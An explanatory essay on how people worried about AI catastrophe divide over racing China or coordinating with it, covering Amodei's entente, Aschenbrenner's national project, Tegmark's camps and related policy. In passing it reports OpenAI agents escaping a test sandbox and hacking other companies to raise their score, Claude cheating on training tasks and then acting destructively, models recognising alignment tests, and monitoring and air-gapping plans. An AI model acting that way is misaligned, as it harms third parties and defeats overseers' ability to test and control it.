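# Racing China or coordinating with it: how people worried about AI catastrophe divide

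## What the two sides share and where they part

People who think advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, disagree about what the United States should do about China. The racing side wants the United States or a group of democracies to build powerful AI first and then use that lead to make the technology safe. The coordination side wants Washington and Beijing to agree to halt or limit the development of AI far beyond human ability, because it expects a race to end badly whoever wins. Both sides fear AI, so their dispute is separate from the louder one with people who think the fear is silly.

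### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. One such system could draft a contract, debug a program and plan a chemistry experiment, where a chess program can only play chess. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly all domains. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a paper against racing, suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used the word for advanced AI in general. The people in this dispute mean the strict sense.)

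The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. AI systems that write code can help build the next AI systems, which write better code. Rapid progress that feeds on itself in this way is called an intelligence explosion. Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models had gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Rendall and his co-authors think the early stages of an intelligence explosion have arguably begun. They also report the sceptics' reply that even the most brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it changes an economy.

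Developers train and run AI models on compute, the computing power that comes chiefly from advanced chips, such as the Nvidia processors in a data centre. In a May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic called compute the most important ingredient of frontier models. Compute matters to foreign policy because chips are physical goods, and a government can block their export.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. This is difficult because training rewards a system for what it does and reveals little about why it does it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) gives an example of what can go wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had broken out of a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation, reached the internet, and hacked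 at least two other companies to raise their score.

OpenAI could still pause its training afterwards. In a loss of control, people no longer have that option, because AI systems pursue goals of their own and people can't correct or stop them. For instance, a superintelligence might have spread copies of itself across the internet, so switching off one machine wouldn't stop it. It could harm people without hating them. Stephen Hawking, in a comparison Rendall and colleagues repeat, likened this to an engineer flooding an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

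The last term, decisive strategic advantage, means a technological superiority large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. If AI could find and destroy every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, it would eliminate the enemy's nuclear deterrent and give its owner such an advantage. Whether any AI could do that is open to doubt. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could thwart these attacks even if a superintelligence planned them.

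### What both sides grant

Neither side thinks there is much time. Amodei, who belongs to the racing side, argued in January 2026 that world-transforming AI could be two years away, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. Academic surveys have given later dates. In a 2023 survey cited by Rendall and his co-authors, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans on nearly all tasks by 2047, though estimates of the time until AGI have fallen quickly in recent years.

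The two sides also agree that the technology could be catastrophic. The essay that Semafor summarised lists AI seizing power as a plausible disaster, along with repression by autocratic states and individuals obtaining bioweapons. In 2023 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that grouped the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Many researchers who now want to stop what those three companies are doing also signed it.

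The third shared belief is that competition reduces safety work. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster than building it safely, so developers who skip the precautions tend to finish first, and the careful ones feel pressure to skip them too. Rendall and colleagues add that a race draws money and staff away from safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together on safety. The racing side does not deny any of this. Amodei, for example, argued that democracies should move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, though these two demands are in tension.

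### A rival a few months behind

Suppose an American company has an AI system that can do most of the work of the company's researchers. Safety tests find signs that the system deceives the people who train it. The best Chinese laboratory is six months behind. The two sides disagree about what to do with this lead, the time by which one country's best AI is ahead of its rival's.

The company could press on, because six months is not much and a pause might hand the future to the Chinese Communist Party. It could stop making the system more capable for four of the six months and put everyone on alignment. Or, before matters got this far, the American government could propose to Beijing that both countries stop, with some way to check that they had.

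The second option is the racing side's reason for wanting a lead. Its supporters argue that a developer can be careful only if it is well ahead of any reckless rival. They conclude that the United States should first get ahead, by keeping chips from China and building faster, and slow down later if it must.

The coordination side disagrees, arguing that rushing to gain a lead uses up years in which people could have worked on alignment, while the lead provides only a few months. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence now, and warn that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep telling each other that it already is.

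### How the dispute took shape

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out much of this vocabulary and the idea that whoever built such a system first might dominate the world. For some years the debate was mainly about the technology. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank whose president is the physicist Max Tegmark, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of their most advanced systems for at least six months. According to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), more than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk, who later founded an AI laboratory.

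China became central to the debate in 2024. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the United States to race for superintelligence and keep a healthy lead. In October Amodei proposed the entente, a strategy in which a coalition of democracies gains a lead in powerful AI and uses that lead to bargain. Tegmark replied that month in an essay arguing that nobody can win such a race. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

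On 22 October 2025 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published the thirty-word *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. About 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month, according to the institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama.

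The institute released a poll on the same day. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, the institute's press release (Hardin, 2026), reports that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and that 5% supported the present state of unregulated development. Tegmark claimed, based on the 5% figure, that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. The figure doesn't support that claim, because someone who dislikes unregulated development may still want America to get there first under rules. The 64% figure is more relevant, although it comes from a campaigner's own poll and doesn't show what people would want if China carried on.

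The Statement has the same gap. Nothing in its thirty words concerns other countries, and Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* described it as aimed at Google, OpenAI and Meta. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, said it was not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense, but a demand for adequate safety measures. Tegmark defended the loose wording by saying that lawyers can settle definitions once the political will exists. That is a fair way to start a campaign, but it leaves open the question of other countries, which the racing side most wants answered. Dawn reported that critics in Silicon Valley and the White House have long said the institute's efforts would cede ground to China.

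In the summer of 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure about its agents, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories asked Washington to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training of its own.

### Two camps, or more

Within two days of the Statement's release, its main organiser published a post on the forum LessWrong titled *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (Tegmark, 2025). In it he divided his own community into Camp A, "Race to superintelligence safely", and Camp B, "Don't race to superintelligence". Tegmark writes that members of Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, and conclude that their own company or country should build it first. Members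 of Camp B, in his description, think racing leads to uncontrollable machines, tyranny or extinction. He had invited the chief executives of all the leading American AI companies to sign the Statement, and none did. He also thought the camps differed on domestic policy, with Camp A content with voluntary commitments and Camp B in favour of binding standards like those for new medicines.

A missing signature is weak evidence of which side someone is on, and Tegmark partly conceded this. An employee of a top company had told him that he would have signed if he had not feared the consequences at work. In the comments, an OpenAI employee gave different reasons. He said that nobody agrees on what superintelligence is, and that a prohibition would probably drive companies or nations to develop it in secret, which he thought would be terrible for safety. Another commenter liked the first condition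 but objected to the second because he did not want a popular vote to settle the matter. Neither commenter was arguing for a race. Which side someone is on also seems only loosely linked to their views on domestic policy, since Amodei called for both AI transparency regulation and export controls in his January 2026 essay.

The most direct objection came from a commenter who fitted neither camp. In the discussion under *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, he argued that people should try for great global coordination but also invest in safety in case that fails, and that a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone. Many people seem to hold some version of this view. Other commenters complained that the title invited tribalism, or that Camp B lumps together those who would never build superintelligence and those who would build it once it was safe. One respondent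 replied that the distinction within Camp B doesn't matter for now, since both groups want the same halt. Another placed himself in "camp D", for doomer, because he believed people can neither stop the technology nor control it.

*Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a reply on the same forum, described the camps as pursuing two plans. Plan 1 is to stop the race through international coordination and build aligned superintelligence later. Plan 2 is to make the transition go well even if the race continues. The author, a self-described alignment pessimist, thought the plans were compatible and that people chose between them based on their beliefs. On this account, people who work on Plan 2 expect a little safety effort to be enough, or at least to be easier than an international slowdown.

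This is a better description than the camps, and it shows why a view about alignment does not settle the matter alone. The choice depends on how hard alignment looks compared with reaching an agreement. A person can be pessimistic about alignment and still work on Plan 2 if a treaty seems even less likely to succeed. One commenter under Tegmark's post had favoured building AI "before someone evil" until he realised how hard alignment is. He now supports a ban to the extent that it has any chance, but keeps working on alignment because he suspects that the ban's chance is small.

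But the plans are only partly compatible. A foundation can fund treaty research and alignment research in the same year, whereas the American government in the example above, with a worrying system and a rival six months behind, must either continue or stop.

### Five questions

Whether to race or coordinate depends first on how long it will take to solve alignment. If researchers need a few months of concentrated work with the help of AI systems, a modest lead could give them enough time. If they need decades, no lead that anyone has proposed is long enough, and it makes little difference which country wins. Even sympathetic experts are unsure how big the danger is. Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023, found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned, power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

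The two sides also disagree about how long the American lead is and whether it would survive theft, smuggling and imitation until it is needed. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* notes that Chinese laboratories remain close to the frontier despite a large American advantage in chips. Anthropic blames this partly on smuggled chips and Chinese use of American compute in foreign data centres, and wants to close those routes. Others think espionage would make any advantage short-lived.

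The choice between racing and coordinating depends partly on how bad a Chinese victory would be. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent, and someone who considers that nearly as bad as extinction will accept considerable risk to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues call the fear reasonable but reply that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. In comparing a Chinese victory with a loss of control over AI, how likely each outcome is matters as much as which is worse.

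Whether the coordination side has anything to offer depends on the remaining two questions. The first is whether China would restrain its own laboratories. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh has concluded that American actors created almost all of the story that China is racing to build superintelligence, but even if China isn't racing, that doesn't mean it has committed to holding back. The second is whether each government could verify that the other was keeping its word, and would accept the monitoring this requires. Inspectors can look for large data centres full of advanced chips, but this may not always work, because better algorithms are likely in the long run to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

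## The case for a lead held by democracies

Dario Amodei has the most developed plan on the racing side. As the head of Anthropic, he has a commercial interest in America continuing to build powerful AI, but he has explained at length what he would use a lead for. He proposed the plan, which he calls the "entente" strategy, in an October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, and has reworked it several times since. Tegmark reports in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, uses the same name and that others privately call the strategy "crush China".

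### The steps of the entente

The plan starts from a guess about how strong AI will become. Amodei expects a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at ten to a hundred times human speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he imagines a government with 100 million such geniuses. It could assign 10 million each to military strategy, weapons research and making drones, and still have 70 million left. He thinks a country only three years behind could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

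The coalition's first step is to secure the chip supply chain by sharing advanced chips and chipmaking machines among its members and refusing to sell either to China. Some smuggling would continue, but Amodei doesn't think this ruins the plan. In February 2025 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that the Chinese company DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 chips of various kinds, some of them smuggled. A million chips would cost tens of billions of dollars, and he thought controls could stop purchases of that size.

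The plan is for democracies to pull ahead while China is short of chips, and to use their better AI to achieve military superiority. They would pool cyberdefences, drone production and intelligence. Amodei wants this lead for more than defence, because he thinks a coalition dominant in AI could contain autocracies and limit how they use AI against their own people.

The coalition then offers to share the benefits. For example, a middle-income country that isn't especially democratic might want new medicines sooner. The coalition could offer it chips, faster approval of drugs developed with AI, and help against cyberattacks. In return, the country would have to meet the coalition's standards and give up AI-powered repression, though it would keep authority over its own affairs. Each new member makes joining more attractive and staying out more of a disadvantage. Amodei hopes that even the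 holdouts will eventually prefer this deal to competing with a stronger opponent.

Under the entente strategy, China loses access to chips and sees its rivals arm themselves long before anyone offers it a share of the benefits, which gives it a reason to hurry. Amodei's best reply is that the two countries will race anyway, because they are longtime adversaries and both can see what the technology is worth. If he is right, the entente does little to provoke the race. But if Rendall and his co-authors are right that China isn't yet racing towards superintelligence, the strategy's early steps could help start the race.

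The entente also depends on powerful AI arriving soon. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chipmaking within 10 to 15 years, but he thought this hardly mattered because he expected the critical period to fall in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. If powerful AI takes until 2040, the coalition will have lost its advantage in chips before it has anything decisive to bargain with.

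### Two reasons for wanting to be ahead

Amodei has a geopolitical argument for a lead and a separate safety argument, and people who quote him often run them together.

The geopolitical argument is about what an autocracy would do with powerful AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei notes that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse. He argues that AI systems could do the surveillance and repression instead. He isn't confident that nuclear weapons would deter a country with such AI, which might, for example, be able to blind the satellites that detect launches. He also worries that an intelligence explosion could make the country in the lead impossible to catch, and concludes that an authoritarian country must not be the first to start one.

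One objection to this argument is that AI products built to defend democracies could strengthen autocracy within them. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* notes that Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and that its model Claude runs on classified networks through partners such as Palantir, whose tools American immigration officers use to track down migrants. Amodei acknowledges the danger, comparing AI-armed democracies to an immune system that can turn on the body. He would permit every use of AI for national defence except those that make a democracy more like its autocratic adversaries, and he rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda altogether.

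Amodei himself says that rule needs new laws to back it. The American government could probably record every conversation on every street corner without violating the Constitution, and AI could now sort the recordings by speaker and loyalty. If a coalition won its lead before passing such laws, the rest of the world would have to trust it to follow the rule.

The safety argument for a lead is that it reduces the pressure to rush. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States and China are level at every stage, it will be rational for both to keep pushing forward because the technology has so much economic and military value. He thought only very strong evidence of danger might change that. He gave the example of American bills to measure and perhaps restrict AI risks, whose opponents say that China will jump ahead if America slows itself down. Amodei, who wants to guard against those risks,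 called this argument "absolutely correct". A country two years ahead can accept a law that delays it by two months, but a country that is level may lose the race because of it.

Amodei then gave an example that has come to represent the whole position. If America is two years ahead, it could spend six months making sure its own systems are safe and still be eighteen months ahead. If the two countries are level, America has to worry both that Chinese systems are unsafe and that China will use them to dominate it, and Amodei thinks it then has no options. He offered the plan as a guess and said it might be futile.

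America can get the two-year lead by speeding up or by slowing China down. Speeding up brings dangerous systems closer, which uses up some of the time for alignment research that the lead was meant to provide. Slowing China widens the gap without bringing those systems closer, which is why Amodei gives export controls such weight, although he expects that America will also have to speed up somewhat.

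A person could accept either argument without the other. Solving alignment would remove the safety argument but leave the geopolitical one as strong as before. If China became a democracy, the geopolitical argument would lose most of its force, but American and Chinese companies would still be racing under separate laws, and each would still feel pressure to skimp on safety.

But the geopolitical argument still depends on alignment, because it matters much less who owns the AI systems if they have goals of their own. A coalition can't achieve military superiority with systems that don't do what it wants, and it would be foolish to share them with its allies.

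### Who spends the lead

In the two-year example, America is a single actor that can decide to be careful for six months, but in reality several American companies are competing with each other. If only Anthropic paused, OpenAI or Google would overtake it. America would still be ahead of China, but nobody would have used the lead for safety.

Amodei's answer is to regulate the companies by law. One government can require the same precautions of every American company, whereas no authority governs both the United States and China. In his January 2026 essay, he proposes export controls to create the buffer against autocracies and a common legal framework to handle the race among companies inside democracies.

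The plan therefore includes domestic regulation. If the United States gains a lead without passing such a law, it gets the geopolitical benefit but very little of the safety benefit. Amodei acknowledged in January that American policymakers had largely rejected both parts of the plan, and he blamed the trillions of dollars at stake. Political opponents of AI regulation who cite China treat the possibility that the lead is too small as a reason never to give up any of it for safety, and the strategy doesn't specify how large the lead must be before they would agree to do so.

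### How hard the January essay expects alignment to be

By January 2026 the six months had become a more general proposal. In his essay, Amodei proposes denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment, which would give democracies a buffer that they can "spend" on building AI more carefully. He calls the result a "slight moderation" in the pace of development. In a footnote he says he doesn't think the buffer can last more than a few years, because China will eventually make its own chips.

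Whether a few years are enough depends on alignment, and Amodei is fairly optimistic about it in the essay. He calls misalignment a real risk that is hard to address, but he denies that it is inevitable, or even that it can be shown from first principles to be probable. He hopes to manage it with better training, tools for inspecting models' internals, monitoring of models in use, and legislation. For 2026 he set Anthropic the goal of training Claude to almost never violate the spirit of its constitution, the document of values and principles that the company uses in training.

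Amodei gives an example of how he expects progress to happen. In an experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat on its training tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, and afterwards it began to behave destructively in other ways. Amodei thinks the model had taken on the character of a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude that it was welcome to cheat because this would help researchers understand the tasks. Cheating was then no longer disobedient, so it no longer led to other destructive behavior.

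A lead helps with problems of this kind because it gives researchers more chances to find a fault, work out its cause and change the training. But Amodei also writes that training probably contains a vast number of such traps, and that some may become evident only when it is too late. He thinks they are particularly likely when AI systems go from being less powerful than humans to more powerful. Tests may not catch them, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests.

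The six-month plan has a serious problem if the worst faults appear only after AI passes human ability. Researchers could test carefully for the whole six months, find nothing wrong, and go ahead with more confidence than before. The plan therefore depends on alignment failures appearing early, while people can still correct them.

### What critics made of it

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with much of the essay and entirely with its case for withholding chips from China. But he thought its aggressively adversarial framing would make good outcomes harder to achieve, and he was dismayed that it ended by affirming the race. He considers the present path likely to kill everyone, and he thought a slight moderation was very little to offer.

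Mowshowitz also accuses Amodei of misdescribing the pessimists. Amodei writes that the usual argument for catastrophe assumes an AI fixed on one narrow goal, whereas real models have many humanlike motives. Mowshowitz replies by quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for more than twenty years. Yudkowsky says the number of goals is irrelevant, because a superintelligence that wants paperclips and staples is as dangerous as one that wants only paperclips. He says theorists talk about a single goal because it is easier to explain. Mowshowitz adds that power is useful for nearly any set of goals.

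The disagreement affects how useful a lead is. If dangerous behaviour comes from accidents of training, researchers can find and fix them. If it comes from being very good at achieving goals, every sufficiently capable system will tend towards it, and fixing faults one at a time is unlikely to be enough. Amodei's best reply is that showing something would be useful to an AI doesn't establish that training will produce it, and that people who build these systems have seen many such neat predictions fail. That is a good reason to doubt that catastrophe is certain, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is fairly unlikely, which a plan that allows a few years for alignment depends on.

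Harlan Stewart, another critic Mowshowitz quotes, objected that Anthropic had reversed the burden of proof. In 2023 the company said it should assume alignment might be extremely hard unless it had sufficient evidence otherwise. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that much more significant action would depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger.

The essay partly answers this. Amodei says that a credible risk is enough for Anthropic to accept significant costs itself, but that a government should meet a higher standard before forcing costs on companies that don't believe in the risk, partly because overreaching rules cause a backlash. The 2023 statement was about how Anthropic should act, so the two positions are compatible. But Anthropic cannot use up America's lead by slowing down alone. Only a government can make every company slow down, and Amodei holds governments to the higher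 standard. By his account, the strongest evidence may arrive late, so if a government waits for it, much of the lead could already be gone.

Mowshowitz also sees little sense in asking how people would manage a country of geniuses over several years, because he thinks it would immediately start building better AI. Amodei discusses this feedback loop and says AI may be one or two years from building its successor by itself, but he uses the loop mainly to explain why a democracy has to reach that point first. The same loop would shorten the time for checking each new system before the next one replaced it. Six months of caution before the loop began would help only if the systems it produced could take over much of the alignment work and people could trust them with it.

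Amodei is much more certain that a negotiated halt would fail than he is about alignment. He writes that if the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and he sees no way to enforce an agreement. He makes a possible exception for biological weapons, because even dictatorships don't want massive bioterrorist attacks. Dictatorships presumably don't want to lose control of their AI either. In the ChinaTalk interview, he had conceded that truly convincing evidence of danger to every country might change things, and said that producing it should be the "number one task" of people who want a pause. Without such evidence, he thought agreements might make things 10% safer, which he considered well worth having.

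### A lead of 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) estimates that American models were at least several months ahead of Chinese ones and says that the United States and its allies could lock in the lead Anthropic wanted, 12 to 24 months, by acting at once. It describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, America has kept its advantage in compute, and China does not match the abilities of the newest American models until 2029 or 2030. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by adopting them faster in its economy and armed forces.

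The paper repeats the safety argument, and Anthropic adds that Chinese companies are less careful to begin with. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. In an American government test using a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are about people misusing AI and are little evidence of whether American companies can align a system more capable than themselves. The paper does not include loss of control among the dangers it describes.

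The paper is also vague about how America would use its lead. In its good scenario, the lead is 12 to 24 months and still growing, and America uses the extra time to set rules and norms for AI. If America were using six months of the lead to be careful, the lead would probably shrink, at least for a while. Anthropic could reply that the chip shortage would slow China more than caution slowed America, so the lead would still grow. That is possible, but the paper doesn't set aside any months for alignment.

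Anthropic also describes the competition as a continuing contest for advantage with no finish line. This is probably more accurate than calling it a race, but it makes the six-month plan harder to carry out. Without a finish line, the leader can't easily work out how much time it has to spare. Every month of lead stays valuable for military and commercial reasons, and someone will always argue that this is the wrong moment to give one up.

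The paper argues that engaging China on AI safety is most likely to succeed when America has a large advantage, because the advantage gives it influence. The paper gives no example of this. If China were far behind, it might well welcome an agreement that stopped America from pulling further ahead. But America would have less need to offer one, and Beijing might suspect that any agreement was designed to keep China in second place.

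### Making companies use it

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, Amodei wrote that the evidence of danger had become undeniable, citing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. He thought serious risks from AI acting on its own might soon follow. He had previously asked mainly for laws that made companies disclose their safety practices, but now he wanted regulation closer to the way America regulates aircraft.

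Under Amodei's proposal, independent testers would examine every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei wants the coalition's members to coordinate these rules so that companies face compatible standards in each country.

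This partly answers Stewart, since Amodei was now asking for binding rules before any disaster. It also gives the government a way to make companies use some of the lead for safety work. A laboratory whose model fails the loss-of-control test has to fix the model before release, and its American competitors face the same test.

However, the power he describes is over deployment. A company could in principle still use a failed model internally to work on the next one, and an intelligence explosion would begin with that kind of internal work. Amodei says that AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, perhaps relatively soon, and that governments might then need stronger measures. He didn't want to design them yet, although by September 2026 he was calling on the industry to pace itself.

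## An American national project that wins first and then stops others

Amodei wants companies to build powerful AI and the government to regulate them. Leopold Aschenbrenner expects the government to run the work itself, and he wants the United States to build superintelligence first and then stop other countries from building it. He spent a year on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. In June 2024, after leaving the company, he published a long series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. He also founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stands to gain if investors share his forecasts.

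### Why the government would take over

In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the United States will have some kind of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He compares the change he expects in Washington to March 2020, when a country that had been ignoring Covid shut down within weeks and Congress appropriated trillions of dollars. He thinks a frightening demonstration, such as an AI system hacking critical infrastructure on its own, could have the same effect.

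Aschenbrenner imagines AI laboratories and cloud companies merging, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture that works for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, though the project wouldn't require them to join the military. Once the dangerous period had passed, companies would develop civilian uses for the technology, as Boeing went from building bombers to airliners.

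One of his reasons is that a company with superintelligence would own the most powerful weapon in the world, and its chief executive might be able to overthrow the government with it. He doesn't trust the laboratories' own boards to prevent this, since their special governance structures collapsed the first time anyone tested them. (He is presumably referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and had to take him back within days.) The army could also seize power in America, but courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained it.

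A merged project could also pause for safety without being overtaken by American competitors, which a company under Amodei's plan could not. Amodei would solve this problem with regulation, but Aschenbrenner fears that regulation would be too slow for an intelligence explosion. He describes officials deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months because the alignment tests look ambiguous, while they receive intelligence that China has stolen the current model. A single chain of command could at least make that decision, though Aschenbrenner isn't confident that it would decide well.

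Aschenbrenner presents most of this as a forecast. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that calling AI a matter of national survival helps create the dangerous world he predicts. The objection has some merit, because Chinese officials can read his essays too. But if AI becomes as powerful as he expects, both governments will notice even without the essays.

### Guarding the model

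A finished AI model is a large file of numbers, so a spy who copied it would have what America had spent trillions of dollars to build. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner says his worst fear is that China will steal an automated AI researcher just before an intelligence explosion. China could then start its own, and America would lose its lead.

He therefore wants data centres that are cut off from outside networks and guarded like military bases. Researchers would work in sealed government facilities under constant monitoring and accept limits on their freedom to leave. Nobody could run code without approval from several people. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes existing facilities of this kind, which have thick concrete walls, armed guards and a ban on everything from phones to fitness trackers. An AI Manhattan Project would probably need more security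 than most of them have.

A company has little reason to accept all this if it slows research by 10% and its competitors don't do the same. But Aschenbrenner argues that the country is better off with 90% of the speed and its secrets intact than with full speed and everything stolen.

The methods behind a model are harder to guard than the model itself. As RAND points out, a developer can keep a model in one secure place, but the know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Aschenbrenner accepts that someone could pass on a key method in an hour-long call. But he thinks only a few dozen people need to know the details of any one breakthrough, and that the government could vet and watch them.

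The defences would also take years to build. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to run such a programme, warns that security can't be added at the end, because redesigning chips takes time. If Washington waited until superintelligence was close, it would have to either press ahead with a model that China could steal or pause until the defences were ready. Pausing would use up part of the lead before any of it had gone to alignment work.

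Aschenbrenner also wants compute from the government. He expects a trillion-dollar cluster of chips that needs about 100 gigawatts of power, and he wants all of it in the United States. Congress would help pay for it. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, and Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain.

### AI systems that align their successors

Developers currently train AI models partly by having people rate the models' behaviour and rewarding the good examples. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner explains why this will stop working. If a superhuman system writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented, a human rater can't tell whether the code contains a back door, and so can't penalise the system for adding one.

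Aschenbrenner's plan is for people to align systems only somewhat smarter than themselves, and for those systems to work out how to align much smarter ones. He has several partial methods for the first step. One AI model can check another's work and flag one suspicious line among a million for a person to examine. Researchers can also train a model to be honest about easy questions and study whether it stays honest about questions that people can't check. Aschenbrenner and his colleagues at OpenAI tried something like this by having small models supervise larger ones, which closed only part of the gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model. He also hopes to build a kind of lie detector from a model's internal activity, and to read the reasoning that models write out before they answer.

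If these methods work, the project will have millions of AI researchers better than the best human ones. Many of them would work on aligning the next generation, which would help align the one after it, and people would demand very strong evidence before each step. In case alignment failed anyway, Aschenbrenner would keep the systems off outside networks, use weaker but trusted models to monitor the stronger ones, and leave biology and chemistry out of the training data where possible.

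Aschenbrenner thinks there is a reasonable chance of aligning the somewhat superhuman systems. The intelligence explosion scares him much more, because AI could go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman in less than a year. By the end, the systems would probably no longer reason in words, and people would depend on automated AI researchers' own reports that everything was going well. He also worries that alignment research may be harder to automate than research that makes AI more capable, since it has fewer clear measures of success. He calls the approach muddling through, and admits in a footnote that it is in some sense a terrible plan.

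### Two years or two months

Aschenbrenner wants a lead so that people have time to think during that year. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he suggests that America might need to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to be more sure of safety, or move a large share of its compute to alignment. A two-year lead would leave room for such a pause, as in Amodei's later example. If the lead were only two months, China could catch up a third of the way through the pause, and Aschenbrenner expects that America would then not pause at all.

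Aschenbrenner combines this reasoning with a stronger claim about war than Amodei makes. He thinks billions of automated scientists and engineers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 people. The coalition's technology was 20 or 30 years ahead of Iraq's. He thinks a gap that large could open in a year or two during an intelligence explosion, and perhaps even in a few months.

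That makes it harder to use the lead for safety work. If a few months are enough to win or lose a war, a president will want to keep the last months of the lead in reserve, along with a margin for error in the intelligence about China. A two-year lead might then leave a year or less for safety work.

### The Commission's recommendation and what followed

Five months after the essays appeared, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, proposed something similar. It published 32 recommendations on 19 November 2024. The top one, in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), was to fund a programme for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. According to MeriTalk, it also wanted the Pentagon to give AI a "DX" rating,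 which would give the work top priority for resources.

The Commission defined AGI as AI that matches people in every cognitive domain and surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task. This definition is much more demanding than what most people mean by AGI, and is close to what people in this dispute call superintelligence. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* describes the Commission as well respected in Washington and says its proposal made every AI policy researcher's phone light up at once.

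Washington has not created the programme. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (December 2024) said that the idea had so far had little influence on American military and industrial policy, and that most politicians wanted a general technological advantage over China. Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) found support in both parties for outcompeting China, and little interest in the administration or Congress in regulating AI. In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department effort to apply AI to scientific research. His order compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, but it didn't merge the laboratories or put AGI under one chain of command. In 2025 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also asked Congress to consider a single agency to deal with China's evasion of export controls and sanctions.

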